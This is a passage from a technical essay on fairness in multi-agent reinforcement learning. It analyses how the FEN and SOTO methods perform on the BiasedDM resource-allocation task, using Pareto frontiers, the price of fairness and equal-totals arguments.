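In practice, a learner has to estimate from experience how its parameters affect everyone's returns. For each action, a recipient calculates an advantage, the amount by which the result exceeded its forecast. The recipients share these advantages, weight them by ∂φ/∂Jₖ and add them up. Each then makes its action more probable if the sum is positive and less probable if it is negative.

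This shared signal is noisy because it doesn't separate the effect of a recipient's own action from the effects of others' actions. Zimmer and colleagues found that training one network first on its own reward and then on the shared signal made it forget what it had learned. SOTO therefore has two networks per recipient. The self-oriented network learns only from the recipient's own reward. It passes its action probabilities to the team-oriented network, which also observes how the recipient's neighbours are doing and learns from the shared signal. A recipient that is behind its neighbours can copy the self-oriented network's recommendation.

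Training moves gradually from the first network to the second. The probability that a recipient acts on its self-oriented network falls linearly from 1 at the start to 0 at the halfway point, after which the self-oriented network stops learning. In a run of 1,000 episodes, the probability would be 0.5 at episode 250 and 0 from episode 500 onwards. Zimmer and colleagues call this probability β, which is unrelated to the trade-off weight. The gradual change needed less data than training the self-oriented network fully before starting on the other.

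Zimmer and colleagues also prove, under standard assumptions, a limit on how far training ends up from the best achievable welfare. That limit depends partly on how much one recipient's actions affect the others, an effect that SOTO's estimates leave out. In BiasedDM this effect is as large as it can be, because every unit given to one recipient is one the other four don't get.

### Results on the original tasks

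Jiang and Lu tested FEN on two tasks in which every resource gives a reward of exactly 1. In job scheduling, four recipients on a small grid share one spot, and whoever stands on it receives 1 per step. In the Matthew effect task, ten recipients chase targets and become larger and faster with each one they catch, which makes the next one easier to catch.

| Task | Learner | Efficiency | Coefficient of variation | Lowest and highest recipient |
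|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheduling | Selfish | 96% of steps used | 1.57 | 0 and 0.88 |
| Job scheduling | FEN | 90% of steps used | 0.17 | 0.18 and 0.28 |
| Matthew effect | Selfish | 791 targets | 0.86 | 1 and 202 |
| Matthew effect | FEN | 830 targets | 0.06 | 79 and 94 |

FEN lost little efficiency in job scheduling and gained some in the Matthew effect task. Much of this efficiency came from the controller. A single policy trained directly on the fair-efficient reward used only 57% of the steps in job scheduling and caught 251 targets in the Matthew effect task.

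When Zimmer and colleagues compared the two methods on the Matthew effect task, the Gini version of SOTO ended with a higher total and a more equal distribution than FEN. In a variant where one of the three resources could be collected by only two recipients, FEN held those two to about the same total as everyone else, while the alpha-fair version of SOTO let them collect many of the items that nobody else could use.

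SOTO depends on communication, though. In job scheduling, its Gini version had a coefficient of variation of 0.12 when recipients could share their advantages with everyone during training. When they could share only with neighbours, the coefficient rose to 1.07, and the alpha-fair version reached 1.61, almost as unequal as selfish learners at 1.64.

In two other tasks, the reward isn't a fixed amount per resource. In Jiang and Lu's manufacturing task, recipients get 0.01 for each gem they collect and 1 for each part they make from gems, and they need different combinations of gems. FEN made 48 finished products, while selfish learners made 19. In Zimmer and colleagues' traffic task, each of nine junctions controls its own lights, and its reward is minus the total waiting time there. Neither task creates a conflict, because the designers want to improve and equalize these same quantities.

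In the traffic task, however, FEN had the worst overall waiting time of all the methods. Zimmer and colleagues suggest that a vicious circle caused this. If several junctions choose a bad sub-policy at once, the average falls, and the junctions that are still doing well are then above it. They choose bad sub-policies too, to move closer to the average, which lowers the average further.

### Choosing the vector in BiasedDM

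In BiasedDM, neither resource counts nor the decision maker's payoffs can measure both fairness and utility. If the vector contains resource counts, FEN's ū is 0.2 no matter who gets the unit, and SOTO's φ gives "always recipient 1" the same score as "always recipient 5". If it contains payoffs, both methods consider a recipient well served when the decision maker has earned a lot from that recipient.

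Kumar and Yeoh ran both methods on resource counts. They call this the obvious choice because they measure fairness on resources and both methods aim at fairness. They also ran the methods on the decision maker's payoffs but omitted those results because they were poor.

They made one exception, training SOTO's self-oriented network on the decision maker's payoffs. In principle this gives SOTO some information about system utility, but very little of it can reach the final policy, because the self-oriented network passes on only the probabilities of taking the unit and of going without. Every payoff is positive, so taking the unit is the best choice for every recipient. A fully trained network would favor taking it for recipient 1, whose payoff is 0.2, as well as for recipient 5, whose payoff is 1.0.

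In other respects, Kumar and Yeoh tried to give the older methods a fair chance. They trained those methods for five times as many steps as their own. They also told FEN's recipients how everyone was doing instead of making them estimate it by gossip, and gave SOTO the whole payoff vector as an input.

### Fitting both methods to a central allocator

FEN and SOTO produce action probabilities for recipients who act independently, while BiasedDM has a central allocator that takes Q-values as input. Kumar and Yeoh tried two ways of connecting FEN and SOTO to this allocator.

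One option was to treat the probabilities as Q-values and pass them to the integer program. With a single unit to allocate, the program gives it to the recipient whose probability of taking it most exceeds its probability of going without. If recipient 2 would take the unit with probability 0.55 and the others with probability 0.5, recipient 2 gets it every time until the probabilities change, although under its own policy it would decline the unit 45% of the time. This interferes with training because both methods use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that needs to learn from actions drawn from the current policy, and the program's allocations are not drawn from it.

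The other method was to go through the recipients in a new random order at each step. Each recipient draws an action from its own policy, and once one has taken the unit, the rest can't have it. Kumar and Yeoh call this masking. It worked better than the integer program, but it gives up the main advantage of a central allocator, which is comparing all the recipients before choosing.

Adapting these methods may by itself greatly reduce their performance. In Kumar and Yeoh's version of the manufacturing task, FEN reached a system utility of only 13, while their own methods reached 95 to 102. Rewards and fairness use the same numbers in that task, so a misaligned fairness signal can't be the cause. A low score for an adapted method is therefore weak evidence about misalignment without an argument for why the signal would produce that score.

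In BiasedDM, masking can also make a method look fairer than it is. Suppose all five recipients are selfish and try to take the unit at every step. The first in the random order gets it, so each has a one-in-five chance. Over 100 steps, the expected system utility is 60 and the expected variance of the shares is 0.2 × 0.8 / 100 = 0.0016. Kumar and Yeoh report variances of 0.0014 for FEN and 0.0015 for SOTO, so the random order alone could account for nearly all of the equality in their results.

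## When the learner sees only who gets the resource

In BiasedDM, FEN and SOTO were close to random choice in the variance of their shares and in their other scores. Both were trained on resource counts, so their reward depends on who received the unit but not on what the decision maker gained. SOTO's self-oriented network is a partial exception, but almost none of what it learns about payoffs can affect the final policy.

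### Scores that match random choice

Kumar and Yeoh report five measures for each learner but do not compare the learners with a random policy. The last two rows of this table add a random policy and strict rotation, which serves recipients 1 to 5 in order and then repeats.

| Policy | System utility | Variance | Minimum share | Generalised Gini | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEN | 59.95 | 0.0014 | 0.15 | 0.33 | −8.15 |
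| SOTO (alpha-fair) | 60.22 | 0.0015 | 0.15 | 0.33 | −8.15 |
| SOTO (generalised Gini) | 60.24 | 0.0015 | 0.15 | 0.33 | −8.15 |
| Random recipient at every step | 60 | 0.0016 | 0.15 | 0.33 | −8.15 |
| Strict rotation | 60 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.39 | −8.05 |

The figures for random choice are expected values. The utility and variance are the same as for five selfish recipients who try to take the unit in a random order. The recipient with the fewest units gets about 15 on average, so the minimum share is 0.15. The last two figures come from a normal approximation to the five counts.

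Random choice has an expected utility of 60, with a standard deviation of about 2.8 per episode, so an average over 50 episodes would typically be off by 0.4. All three learners are within that distance of 60. FEN's variance of 0.0014 is harder to compare with random choice's 0.0016, because Kumar and Yeoh don't state how many episodes are behind the FEN and SOTO scores, or how much the scores varied. Over 50 episodes, the difference would be an ordinary fluctuation, but over 250, FEN's result would be nearly three standard errors below 0.0016, and FEN would probably have learned something. Even if the difference is real, FEN removed only an eighth of the inequality that random choice leaves.

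The scores are therefore not good evidence that either method learned to share. They suggest only that the recipients learned to take the unit when they could, and even that has little effect on utility. If every recipient took an available unit with probability 1/2, all five would decline it in one step out of 32, and utility would still be 58.

Rotation gives everyone exactly 20 units and needs only a counter. A designer who wants only equal shares, and who can serve any recipient at any step, has no reason to train a policy. Training one is worthwhile when some recipients are unavailable at times, when an assignment affects later ones, or when the decision maker wants to earn more while keeping inequality under a limit.

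### The best utility for a given variance

How much more the decision maker could earn in BiasedDM depends on how much inequality the designer accepts. Write each share as zᵢ = 0.2 + dᵢ, where the five deviations dᵢ sum to zero. Then

utility = 60 + 20 Σ (i − 3)dᵢ and variance = (1/5) Σ dᵢ²

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, utility at a given variance is highest when the deviations are proportional to i − 3. The best shares therefore rise in equal steps from recipient 1 to recipient 5:

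zᵢ = 0.2 + c(i − 3)

They yield a utility of 60 + 200c and have a variance of 2c². Eliminating c gives the Pareto frontier:

best utility at variance v = 60 + 200√(v/2) ≈ 60 + 141√v

At c = 0.01, the recipients get 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 units, utility is 62 and the variance is 0.0002. The formula holds up to c = 0.1, where recipient 1 gets nothing, utility is 80 and the variance is 0.02. To raise utility above 80, the decision maker has to give the units to fewer and fewer recipients, until recipient 5 gets them all, utility is 100 and the variance is 0.16.

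The decision maker's utility gain grows with the square root of the variance, so the frontier is steepest near equality. Allowing a variance of 0.0001 raises utility by 1.4 units, but doubling that gain requires four times the variance.

The best possible utility is 65.3 at FEN's variance of 0.0014 and 65.5 at SOTO's 0.0015. Both methods fell about 5 short of this. Averaging over episodes doesn't explain the gap, because the frontier is concave, so a policy whose variance fluctuates can only do worse on average than one with the same average variance held constant.

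But random choice is fairer in a way that the variance within an episode doesn't measure. At a variance of 0.0016, the best policy gives recipient 1 about 14 units and recipient 5 about 26 in every episode. Under random choice, the recipient who gets the least changes from episode to episode. Over ten episodes, the variance of the average shares falls to 0.00016 under random choice and stays at 0.0016 under the policy that favours recipient 5. If the same five drivers work for the firm every day, they will notice this difference.

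### The cost of fairness and the cost of not seeing payoffs

Equal shares yield 60 when the maximum is 100. This loss has nothing to do with what a learner can see, because anyone who insists on exact equality in BiasedDM gets 60. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, in *The Price of Fairness*, define the cost of a fairness requirement as a fraction of the maximum:

price of fairness = (highest total utility − total utility of the fair allocation) / highest total utility

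For exact equality in BiasedDM, it is (100 − 60)/100, or 40%.

One of their examples is air traffic. Researchers had published many methods for minimising the total cost of flight delays, but most went unused, apparently because some airlines would have lost out. In such cases the most efficient schedule may not be a real option, and the price of fairness measures how much efficiency is lost by choosing an acceptable one.

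Bertsimas and colleagues prove upper limits on the price of fairness under proportional fairness, which is alpha-fairness at α = 1, and under max-min fairness. Their version of max-min fairness divides each recipient's utility by the most that recipient could get, then makes the lowest result as large as possible. With five recipients who could all reach the same maximum utility, the price is at most 30.6% under proportional fairness and 44.4% under max-min fairness.

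These limits are about what recipients gain, but the formulas also work if the decision maker's payoff from each recipient replaces that recipient's utility. Both rules then prescribe equal shares in BiasedDM. The price of fairness is 40%, above the 30.6% limit, because the maximums are unequal. The decision maker could earn 20 by always serving recipient 1 and 100 by always serving recipient 5. Another theorem by Bertsimas and colleagues covers unequal maximums and gives limits of 73% and 67% here. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) sharpens these results and finds that the worst-case price peaks when one recipient's maximum is large and the others are very small. With a payoff of 1 for recipient 5 and almost nothing for the rest, equal shares would lose nearly 80% of the utility.

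The price of fairness is defined for a decision maker who knows all the utilities. A resource-only learner can lose more utility, because it has no information about which permitted allocation is best. In BiasedDM its expected utility is 60 however much inequality the designer permits, provided any inequality is as likely to favour one recipient as another. The total loss is therefore 40, and the designer's tolerance for inequality determines how much of it comes from the fairness constraint.

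| Variance allowed | Best utility | Loss from fairness | Further loss from not seeing payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.0002 | 62 | 38 | 2 |
| 0.0015 | 65.5 | 34.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.005 | 70 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.02 | 80 | 20 | 20 |

When shares in BiasedDM must be exactly equal, only one utility is possible, so a designer can use a resource-only method without losing utility. If the designer would accept a variance of 0.02, hiding the payoffs loses as much utility as requiring fairness does.

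### Equal counts with very different utilities

The zero in the first row depends on the payoffs staying constant. Suppose instead there are two recipients and two rounds, with one unit to allocate in each round.

| | Payoff from recipient A | Payoff from recipient B |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Round 2 | 1 | 10 |

Serving A and then B yields 20, while serving B and then A yields 2. Each recipient gets one unit in both cases, so the variance is zero and every fairness function scores the two orders the same. A learner that sees only the resource gets no signal favoring the order that yields ten times as much. Raising the larger payoff to 1,000 would make the ratio 1,000 to 1.

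The fairness requirement causes no loss in this example, because 20 is also the most that the decision maker could earn without it. The whole loss of 18 occurs because the learner doesn't see the payoffs. Under exact equality in BiasedDM, by contrast, the whole loss comes from the fairness requirement.

Most real allocation problems probably involve some of both. If a company's share of the fare varies from trip to trip, as Uber's does, a dispatcher could give every driver the same number of trips and still earn very different amounts depending on which trips each driver got. Giving the learner more information, such as each driver's location, wouldn't solve this. The learner might be able to work out which driver would be more profitable, but its reward would give it no incentive to do so.

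Halpern and Shah (2021), in *Fair and Efficient Resource Allocation with Partial Information*, use almost the same example. They divide indivisible goods among people who value them differently, and they require that nobody prefer another person's bundle once one good is removed from it. With two people, two goods and no information about preferences, this means giving each person one good. Each might want only the good the other received, so the loss has no upper limit.

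### In defence of equal shares

When nobody knows the payoffs, equal shares give the decision maker the best guarantee of any fixed shares. Suppose a designer must set the shares of n recipients before learning their payoffs, which are constant and not negative. At least one recipient must get a share of 1/n or less, and if only that recipient yields anything, the decision maker earns at most 1/n of the best possible utility. No choice of shares can therefore guarantee more than 1/n. Equal shares do guarantee 1/n, because they earn the average payoff, which is at least 1/n of the largest. With five recipients, the guarantee is 20% of the best possible utility. In BiasedDM, equal shares earn 60%, because the four recipients other than the highest-paying one also yield something.

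If payoffs change over time, strict rotation loses this guarantee. In the two-round example, it earns only 10% of the maximum if it starts with B. Drawing a new random order for each round of n steps gives every recipient a 1/n chance at every step, which restores the guarantee for expected utility as long as the payoffs don't depend on the draw. In the two-round example, a coin toss between the two orders earns 11 on average. This shuffled rotation has the same expected utility as random choice and keeps the counts exactly equal after every full round, so it is a better baseline for a resource-only learner than either random choice or a fixed rotation.

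The 1/n limit has a close parallel in voting theory. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) surveys work on the loss that occurs when a rule must choose an outcome with limited information about people's preferences. Distortion is the highest possible total utility divided by the total that the rule achieves, in the worst case. A rule that guarantees 1/n of the best total therefore has a distortion of n. If voters only rank m candidates and their utilities can be any size, the distortion of picking a candidate at random grows in proportion to m, and *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) notes that no rule can avoid such growth. The reason is similar too, since a ranking doesn't show which voters care a lot and which don't care at all.

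Halpern and Shah also measure the combined effect of missing information and a fairness requirement. They scale each person's values to sum to 1. Without a fairness requirement, the lowest possible distortion is n, and giving everything to one person achieves it. With the requirement, and with everyone ranking all the goods, the best deterministic rule has a distortion that grows with n². A randomized rule reduces this to order n. Shuffling the rotation helps for the same reason, since no fixed arrangement of payoffs can be bad for every order.

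The economist Abba Lerner made an older argument for equality under ignorance. As *Generalized Probabilistic Egalitarianism* (2007) summarises his 1944 theorem, an equal distribution of income is optimal if nobody knows which person has which utility function. The theorem's most controversial assumption is that every way of matching people to utility functions is equally likely. *Uncertainty, equality, fraternity* re-examines it with imprecise probabilities, which don't require a single number for each possibility.

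In BiasedDM, Lerner's argument is less useful than the guarantee of 1/n. The argument assumes that extra income is worth less to people who already have a lot, but the hundredth unit given to recipient 5 yields 1.0, just as the first does. If each of the five payoffs is equally likely to belong to any of the five recipients, giving every unit to recipient 1 has an expected utility of 60, the same as equal shares. Someone who cares only about expected utility therefore has no reason to divide the units equally, and the argument for doing so has to rest on the worst case or on fairness itself.

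These arguments apply to a decision maker who doesn't know the payoffs. The taxi firm knows its own commission, and its dispatcher lacks that information only because the learning method accepts a single reward vector. Even knowing only the order of the five payoffs would help, because the firm could then give the recipients 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 units, from the lowest payoff to the highest. This earns at least as much as equal shares whatever the payoffs are, and it raises the guarantee from 20% to 22%. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (2019) shows a similar benefit in voting, where a rule that uses a limited number of queries about actual utilities does significantly better than any rule based only on rankings.

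### When nobody gets anything

A fairness measure also has to distinguish equal shares from no shares, and variance doesn't. If nobody receives a unit, every entry of the payoff vector is zero, so the variance is zero too, which is a perfect score. This happened in Kumar and Yeoh's Job environment, where four recipients move around a grid and only one square gives a reward. The alpha-fair version of SOTO, which wasn't trained to minimise variance, failed to learn the task and ended with a system utility of 0. Its variance of 0 was the best of any method in that comparison, and its sum of logarithms, −55.21, was the worst.

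A learner that does train on variance may be pushed toward this outcome. Suppose the allocator in BiasedDM could withhold the unit, and its only reward at each step were the reduction in the variance of the shares so far. If it serves the five recipients in turn, the variance changes as follows.

| Step | Variance after the step | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.160 | −0.160 |
| 2 | 0.060 | 0.100 |
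| 3 | 0.027 | 0.033 |
| 4 | 0.010 | 0.017 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.010 |

The rewards sum to zero, the same as the reward for withholding every unit. But the penalty comes first, so any discounting makes the sum negative. At γ = 0.9 it is −0.024, so the learner does better by never allocating anything. Even without discounting, the learner may get stuck withholding every unit, because it has to explore several steps past a large penalty before it receives the rewards that cancel it.

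Kumar and Yeoh reduce this problem with randomised warm starts, which give each recipient a small imaginary history at the start of an episode. In BiasedDM, with variance as the fairness function, each recipient starts with a random amount between 1.75 and 2.25 units, so the shares are calculated as if about ten units had already been allocated. If everyone starts with exactly 2, the first real unit gives one recipient a share of 3/11 and leaves the others with 2/11. The variance rises to only 0.0013, compared with 0.16 without a warm start. Because the starting amounts vary, some recipients begin slightly behind, and the learner can find out early that serving them improves fairness. Kumar and Yeoh report that warm starts, together with gradually discounting old allocations, made learning significantly more stable. They did not use either method for FEN and SOTO.

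Warm starts reduce the fairness penalty for the first allocation, but they don't change which outcomes count as perfectly fair. If the allocator withholds every unit, the imaginary shares shrink with each step and their variance falls towards zero.

Zimmer and colleagues address the problem by requiring the fairness function to satisfy an efficiency condition. Without it, they point out, giving everyone nothing would be as good as giving everyone 100. They also argue that it would be unfair to refuse somebody a gain in the name of equity when that gain leaves nobody else worse off. In BiasedDM, the generalised Gini function is 0 if nobody receives anything and 0.3875 for equal shares. The condition protects the recipients from waste but doesn't help the decision maker, because both orders in the two-round example are equally efficient in units.

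Philosophers call the same problem the levelling-down objection. If equality is valuable in itself, taking things from the better-off is an improvement in one respect, even if nobody gains. Many people find that absurd. The usual reply is that equality is only one value among several, and that levelling down improves equality but makes the outcome worse overall because it sacrifices welfare.

The objective (1 − β)U + βF combines equality and utility in the same way as that reply. Equal shares and no shares both have F = 0, but equal shares have a utility of 60, so they score higher at any β below 1. The reply is less reassuring when perfect equality is impossible. If an episode consisted of a single unit, giving it to recipient 5 would yield a utility of 1 and a variance of 0.16. At any β above about 0.86, throwing the unit away would score higher than giving it to recipient 5. The reply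 therefore works in practice only if the other values get enough weight. A designer who thinks the unit should never go to waste needs a fairness function that satisfies the efficiency condition, or a rule that the allocator must always assign the unit.

BiasedDM has such a rule, since the decision maker must choose one of the five recipients at every step. The rule would be harmful in another of Kumar and Yeoh's environments, JobAlloc, where four recipients share one job. A recipient can take the job only if it was vacant at the start of the step, so every handover leaves it idle for one step. If the allocator always had to keep the job occupied, the first recipient to get it would keep it for the whole episode.

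## When the learner equalises the decision maker's own payoffs

The designer can instead fill the reward vector with the decision maker's payoffs. This gives the learner information about system utility that resource counts lack, but FEN and SOTO then train it to even out the totals the decision maker has earned from each recipient.

Kumar and Yeoh report that policies trained this way did poorly on both utility and resource fairness, but they don't give the numbers. They explain that such a policy "tries to equalize the accumulated value from the decision maker's perspective". BiasedDM is simple enough that we can calculate what a policy would score if it did this perfectly.

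### Equal totals in BiasedDM

The decision maker earns 1.0 from giving one unit to recipient 5. To earn the same amount from each of the others, it has to give 1.25 units to recipient 4, 1.67 to recipient 3, 2.5 to recipient 2 and 5 to recipient 1. In total it gives out 11.42 units and earns 5.0, or 0.438 per unit. If vᵢ is the payoff per unit given to recipient i, earning the same total from each recipient requires shares proportional to 1/vᵢ.

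| Recipient | Payoff per unit | Share under equal totals | Earned under equal totals | Earned under equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.438 | 8.76 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.219 | 8.76 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.146 | 8.76 | 12 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.109 | 8.76 | 16 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.088 | 8.76 | 20 |
| All | | 1 | 43.8 | 60 |

The utility of 43.8 is 27% lower than under equal shares, and the variance of the shares is 0.016 instead of 0. The other three measures that Kumar and Yeoh report also get worse, with the minimum share falling from 0.2 to 0.088, the generalised Gini score from 0.39 to 0.23, and the sum of logarithms from −8.05 to −8.92.

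A decision maker can usually earn more by accepting some inequality. At a variance of 0.016, the best policy on the Pareto frontier earns 78. Reversing the five shares that equalise totals, so that recipient 5 gets 0.438 and recipient 1 gets 0.088, leaves the variance unchanged and earns 76.2. Equal totals, however, earn only 1.8 more than the worst policy with that variance, because they give the most units to the recipients who yield the least.

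### Why equal totals never earn more than equal shares

The same comparison holds for any number of recipients n, as long as their payoffs are positive and constant. Let k be the amount that the decision maker earns from each recipient per step. Then zᵢ = k/vᵢ, and since the shares sum to 1, k = 1/Σ(1/vᵢ). The decision maker earns k from each of n recipients, so

utility per step = n / Σ(1/vᵢ)

This is the harmonic mean of the payoffs. Equal shares earn the ordinary arithmetic mean, (1/n)Σvᵢ. To prove that the harmonic mean is never higher, it is enough to show that

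(Σvᵢ)(Σ1/vᵢ) ≥ n²

Multiplying out the left side gives n terms vᵢ/vᵢ, which all equal 1, and n(n − 1)/2 pairs vᵢ/vⱼ + vⱼ/vᵢ. Each pair has the form x + 1/x with x positive, so its sum is at least 2, because x + 1/x − 2 = (x − 1)²/x ≥ 0. The left side is therefore at least n + n(n − 1) = n². The two sides are equal only if every ratio is 1, which means all the payoffs are the same.

If the payoffs differ at all, then, equal shares give both a higher utility and a lower variance than equal totals.

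How much utility the decision maker loses depends mostly on the smallest payoff. The sum Σ(1/vᵢ) is always larger than 1 divided by the smallest payoff, so utility per step is less than n times that payoff. Suppose recipient 1's payoff in BiasedDM falls from 0.2 to 0.01. Equalising the totals then yields less than 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 per step, or 5 per episode, whatever the payoffs of the other four recipients. The exact figure is 4.7 per episode, compared with 56.2 for equal shares. Recipient 1 gets about 94% of the units because each one adds little to its total, and the variance rises to 0.137, close to the maximum of 0.16.

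### The same problem in Wi-Fi

Wi-Fi networks have this problem. Devices share one radio channel, and the standard's rules give them roughly equal throughput, which is the amount of data each transfers per second. A slow device needs much more airtime to transfer the same data, so it slows the others down. Engineers have known about this since 2003 and call it the performance anomaly.

Høiland-Jørgensen, Kazior and colleagues (2017), in *Ending the Anomaly*, tested a network with two fast stations and one slow one. Under the usual rules, the slow station took up 79% of the airtime by their calculation, and the three stations together received 18.7 megabits per second. When the researchers gave each station a third of the airtime, the total rose to 76.4 megabits per second.

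The harmonic mean predicts the lower figure fairly well. According to their model, the three stations could have reached 97.3, 101.1 and 6.5 megabits per second if each had the channel to itself, and the harmonic mean of these rates is 17.2. The arithmetic mean is only 68.3, though, so equal airtime doesn't explain the whole increase to 76.4. The fast stations also received their data in larger batches after the change, so they received more data in the same airtime.

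The slow station's throughput fell from 5.3 to 2.0 megabits per second. Its owner could reasonably object, because Wi-Fi users want throughput. Recipient 1 in BiasedDM has no similar argument for getting 44% of the units, because the payoffs there measure only the decision maker's gain.

Høiland-Jørgensen and colleagues mention that proportional fairness, which maximises the sum of the logarithms of the throughputs, leads to equal airtime in Wi-Fi. *Rigorous and Practical Proportional-fair Allocation for Multi-rate Wi-Fi* (2014) describes a proportional-fair scheme that also gives all stations equal airtime. These schemes compute fairness on throughput but equalise the resource, airtime. A learner that records the decision maker's payoffs could also equalise the resource in BiasedDM, depending on its fairness function.

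### The effect of α

Suppose the learner applies alpha-fairness to the totals vᵢzᵢ. At the best allocation, moving a little of one recipient's share to another can't raise the score, so the derivative with respect to zᵢ must be the same for every recipient. That derivative is vᵢ^(1−α) · zᵢ^(−α), and solving for the share gives

zᵢ ∝ vᵢ^((1−α)/α)

| α | Exponent of vᵢ | Recipient 1's share | Recipient 5's share | System utility | Variance |
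|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.067 | 0.333 | 73.3 | 0.0089 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.179 | 0.215 | 61.7 | 0.00015 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 60 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.309 | 0.138 | 51.9 | 0.0037 |
| ∞ | −1 | 0.438 | 0.088 | 43.8 | 0.016 |

Recipients with high payoffs get larger shares when α is below 1 and smaller shares when it is above 1. As α approaches infinity, alpha-fairness becomes maximin, which equalises the totals completely.

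At α = 1 the payoffs make no difference, because log(vᵢzᵢ) = log vᵢ + log zᵢ and no policy can change log vᵢ. The learner can only improve the sum of log zᵢ, just as if the vector contained resource counts. For example, suppose recipients 1 and 5 have each received 20 units, so their totals are 4 and 20. Another unit would add 0.2 to recipient 1's total or 1.0 to recipient 5's. Both are increases of 5%, so they raise the sum of logarithms equally and neither recipient has priority.

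In *Group-Fair Online Allocation in Continuous Time*, Cayci, Gupta and Eryilmaz (2020) apply alpha-fairness to a client who divides a limited amount of time among groups of freelancers. They compute it on the reward the client collects from each group, so they too base fairness on the decision maker's payoffs. With logarithmic utility, every group gets the same amount of time whatever its rewards. If one group earns the client £60 an hour and another £20, this equal split earns the client an average of £40 an hour. Under maximin, the second group gets three quarters of the time and the average drops to £30.

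Values of α below 1 can even work well. At α = 0.5, the shares are proportional to the payoffs, which puts the policy on the Pareto frontier. This is true for any constant payoffs because, for a given variance, the best shares deviate from the average share in proportion to the payoffs' deviations from the average payoff. At α = 0.9, utility is less than 0.1 below the frontier. However, the payoffs then determine how unequal the shares are. If recipient 1's payoff were 0.01, its share at α = 0.5 would be only 0.4%.

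Recording payoffs also has an advantage when they change over time. In the example with two rounds and payoffs of 10 and 1, serving A and then B produces totals of 10 and 10, while the opposite order produces totals of 1 and 1. The sum of logarithms, the minimum and the generalised Gini score are all higher for the first order, so a learner that uses any of them can find the better order. Variance is zero for both orders, so it can't distinguish them.

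### The generalised Gini function and FEN

The generalised Gini function with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on equalises the totals completely in BiasedDM. As long as the recipients' ranking stays the same, the function is an ordinary weighted sum of their totals. Its maximum is therefore at a corner of the set of possible outcomes, where some recipients have equal totals and the rest have nothing. The best recipients to leave out are those with the lowest payoffs, so only five outcomes could be the maximum.

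| Recipients served | Total earned from each | Generalised Gini score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 8.76 | 16.97 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 15.58 | 14.61 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 25.53 | 11.17 |
| 4, 5 | 44.44 | 8.33 |
| 5 | 100 | 6.25 |

Equal shares score 14.25, well below the score in the first row. Zimmer and colleagues used weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on in their experiments. Those weights would halve every score here without changing the order.

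The generalised Gini function behaves differently if recipient 1's payoff per unit, v₁, is very low. Taking one unit from recipient 1 and dividing it among the other four, so that their totals stay equal, raises each of those totals by 0.156. Their combined weight is 0.9375, so the score gains 0.146, but it loses v₁ because recipient 1 is now the worst off and has a weight of 1. The transfer therefore raises the score whenever v₁ is below 0.146. When v₁ is 0.01, recipient 1 gets 94% of the units under maximin but none under the generalised Gini function.

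FEN's reward has a similar limit. In BiasedDM, with Jiang and Lu's ε of 0.1, equal totals give every recipient a fair-efficient reward of 0.88. Leaving out recipient 1 and equalising the other four lowers the reward to 0.36 for those four and 0.11 for recipient 1. But if recipient 1's payoff is 0.01, equal totals give each recipient a reward of only 0.09. Recipient 1 then has a higher reward when it never receives the unit, because the average total is so much higher. Jiang and Lu's second proposition, that optimal policies lead to an equal allocation, fails for payoffs this unequal even if "equal" refers to the totals.

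### What the omitted runs could have found

Kumar and Yeoh's explanation fits both FEN and the Gini version of SOTO under BiasedDM's actual payoffs. Either method would move towards equal totals if it learned what its objective rewards, and a result of 43.8 with a variance of 0.016 is poor.

The explanation doesn't fit the alpha-fair version of SOTO if α is near 1. Kumar and Yeoh write that they trained SOTO with the objectives from Zimmer and colleagues' paper, which uses α = 0.9 in its experiments. If they kept that value, a perfectly trained policy would have a utility of 61.7 and almost equal shares. With the randomness that masking adds, the variance would be roughly 0.0018. The run on payoffs should therefore have earned slightly more than the published run on resource counts and been slightly less fair, rather than doing poorly on both measures.

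A bad result for this version would need another cause, most likely failed learning. At α = 0.9, the weight Jₖ^(−α) that SOTO gives to each recipient's advantage is 63 for an estimated return of 0.01 but only 0.14 for one of 8.76. A recipient that has received almost nothing can therefore dominate the update, and a small error in its estimated return changes the update a lot. Kumar and Yeoh avoided warm starts with the logarithm in their own methods for a related reason, its sensitivity near zero. Adapting SOTO to a central allocator could also have interfered with training, as it may have in their other environments.

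The five recipients' shares would help to distinguish these explanations. A policy that had learned to equalise the totals would give recipients 1 to 5 about 44, 22, 15, 11 and 9 units. One that had failed to learn probably wouldn't produce this split, and might instead give most of the units to one arbitrary recipient. Kumar and Yeoh describe all the omitted runs together, so we can't tell from their description whether they all failed for the same reason.

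### When equal totals are the right target

Equalising the decision maker's total payoffs across recipients makes sense when those payoffs are strictly proportional to what the recipients gain. It also makes sense when the decision maker needs something from every recipient and can't replace one contribution with another, because equal totals can then be the best way to maximise utility.

Jiang and Lu's manufacturing task works this way. Each of the five recipients makes a different part, and a finished product needs one of each, so the recipient with the fewest parts determines how many products the plant can make. When Jiang and Lu trained the recipients to maximise their average reward, the most productive one made 71 parts and the plant completed 9 products. With FEN, the most productive recipient made 63 parts and the plant completed 48 products.

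If the payoffs in BiasedDM were quantities of five such parts, equal totals would provide enough parts for 8.76 products, while equal shares would provide enough for only 4. The designer should then measure system utility by the smallest total instead of the sum of the payoffs.

Equal totals can also be fair when the thing being divided is work. Suppose five volunteers have each promised to raise £100 for a charity. One raises £20 an hour and has to work for five hours, while another raises £100 an hour and has to work for one. The charity's income from each volunteer is the right quantity to equalise here because they each agreed to raise the same amount.

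## Estimating utility and fairness separately

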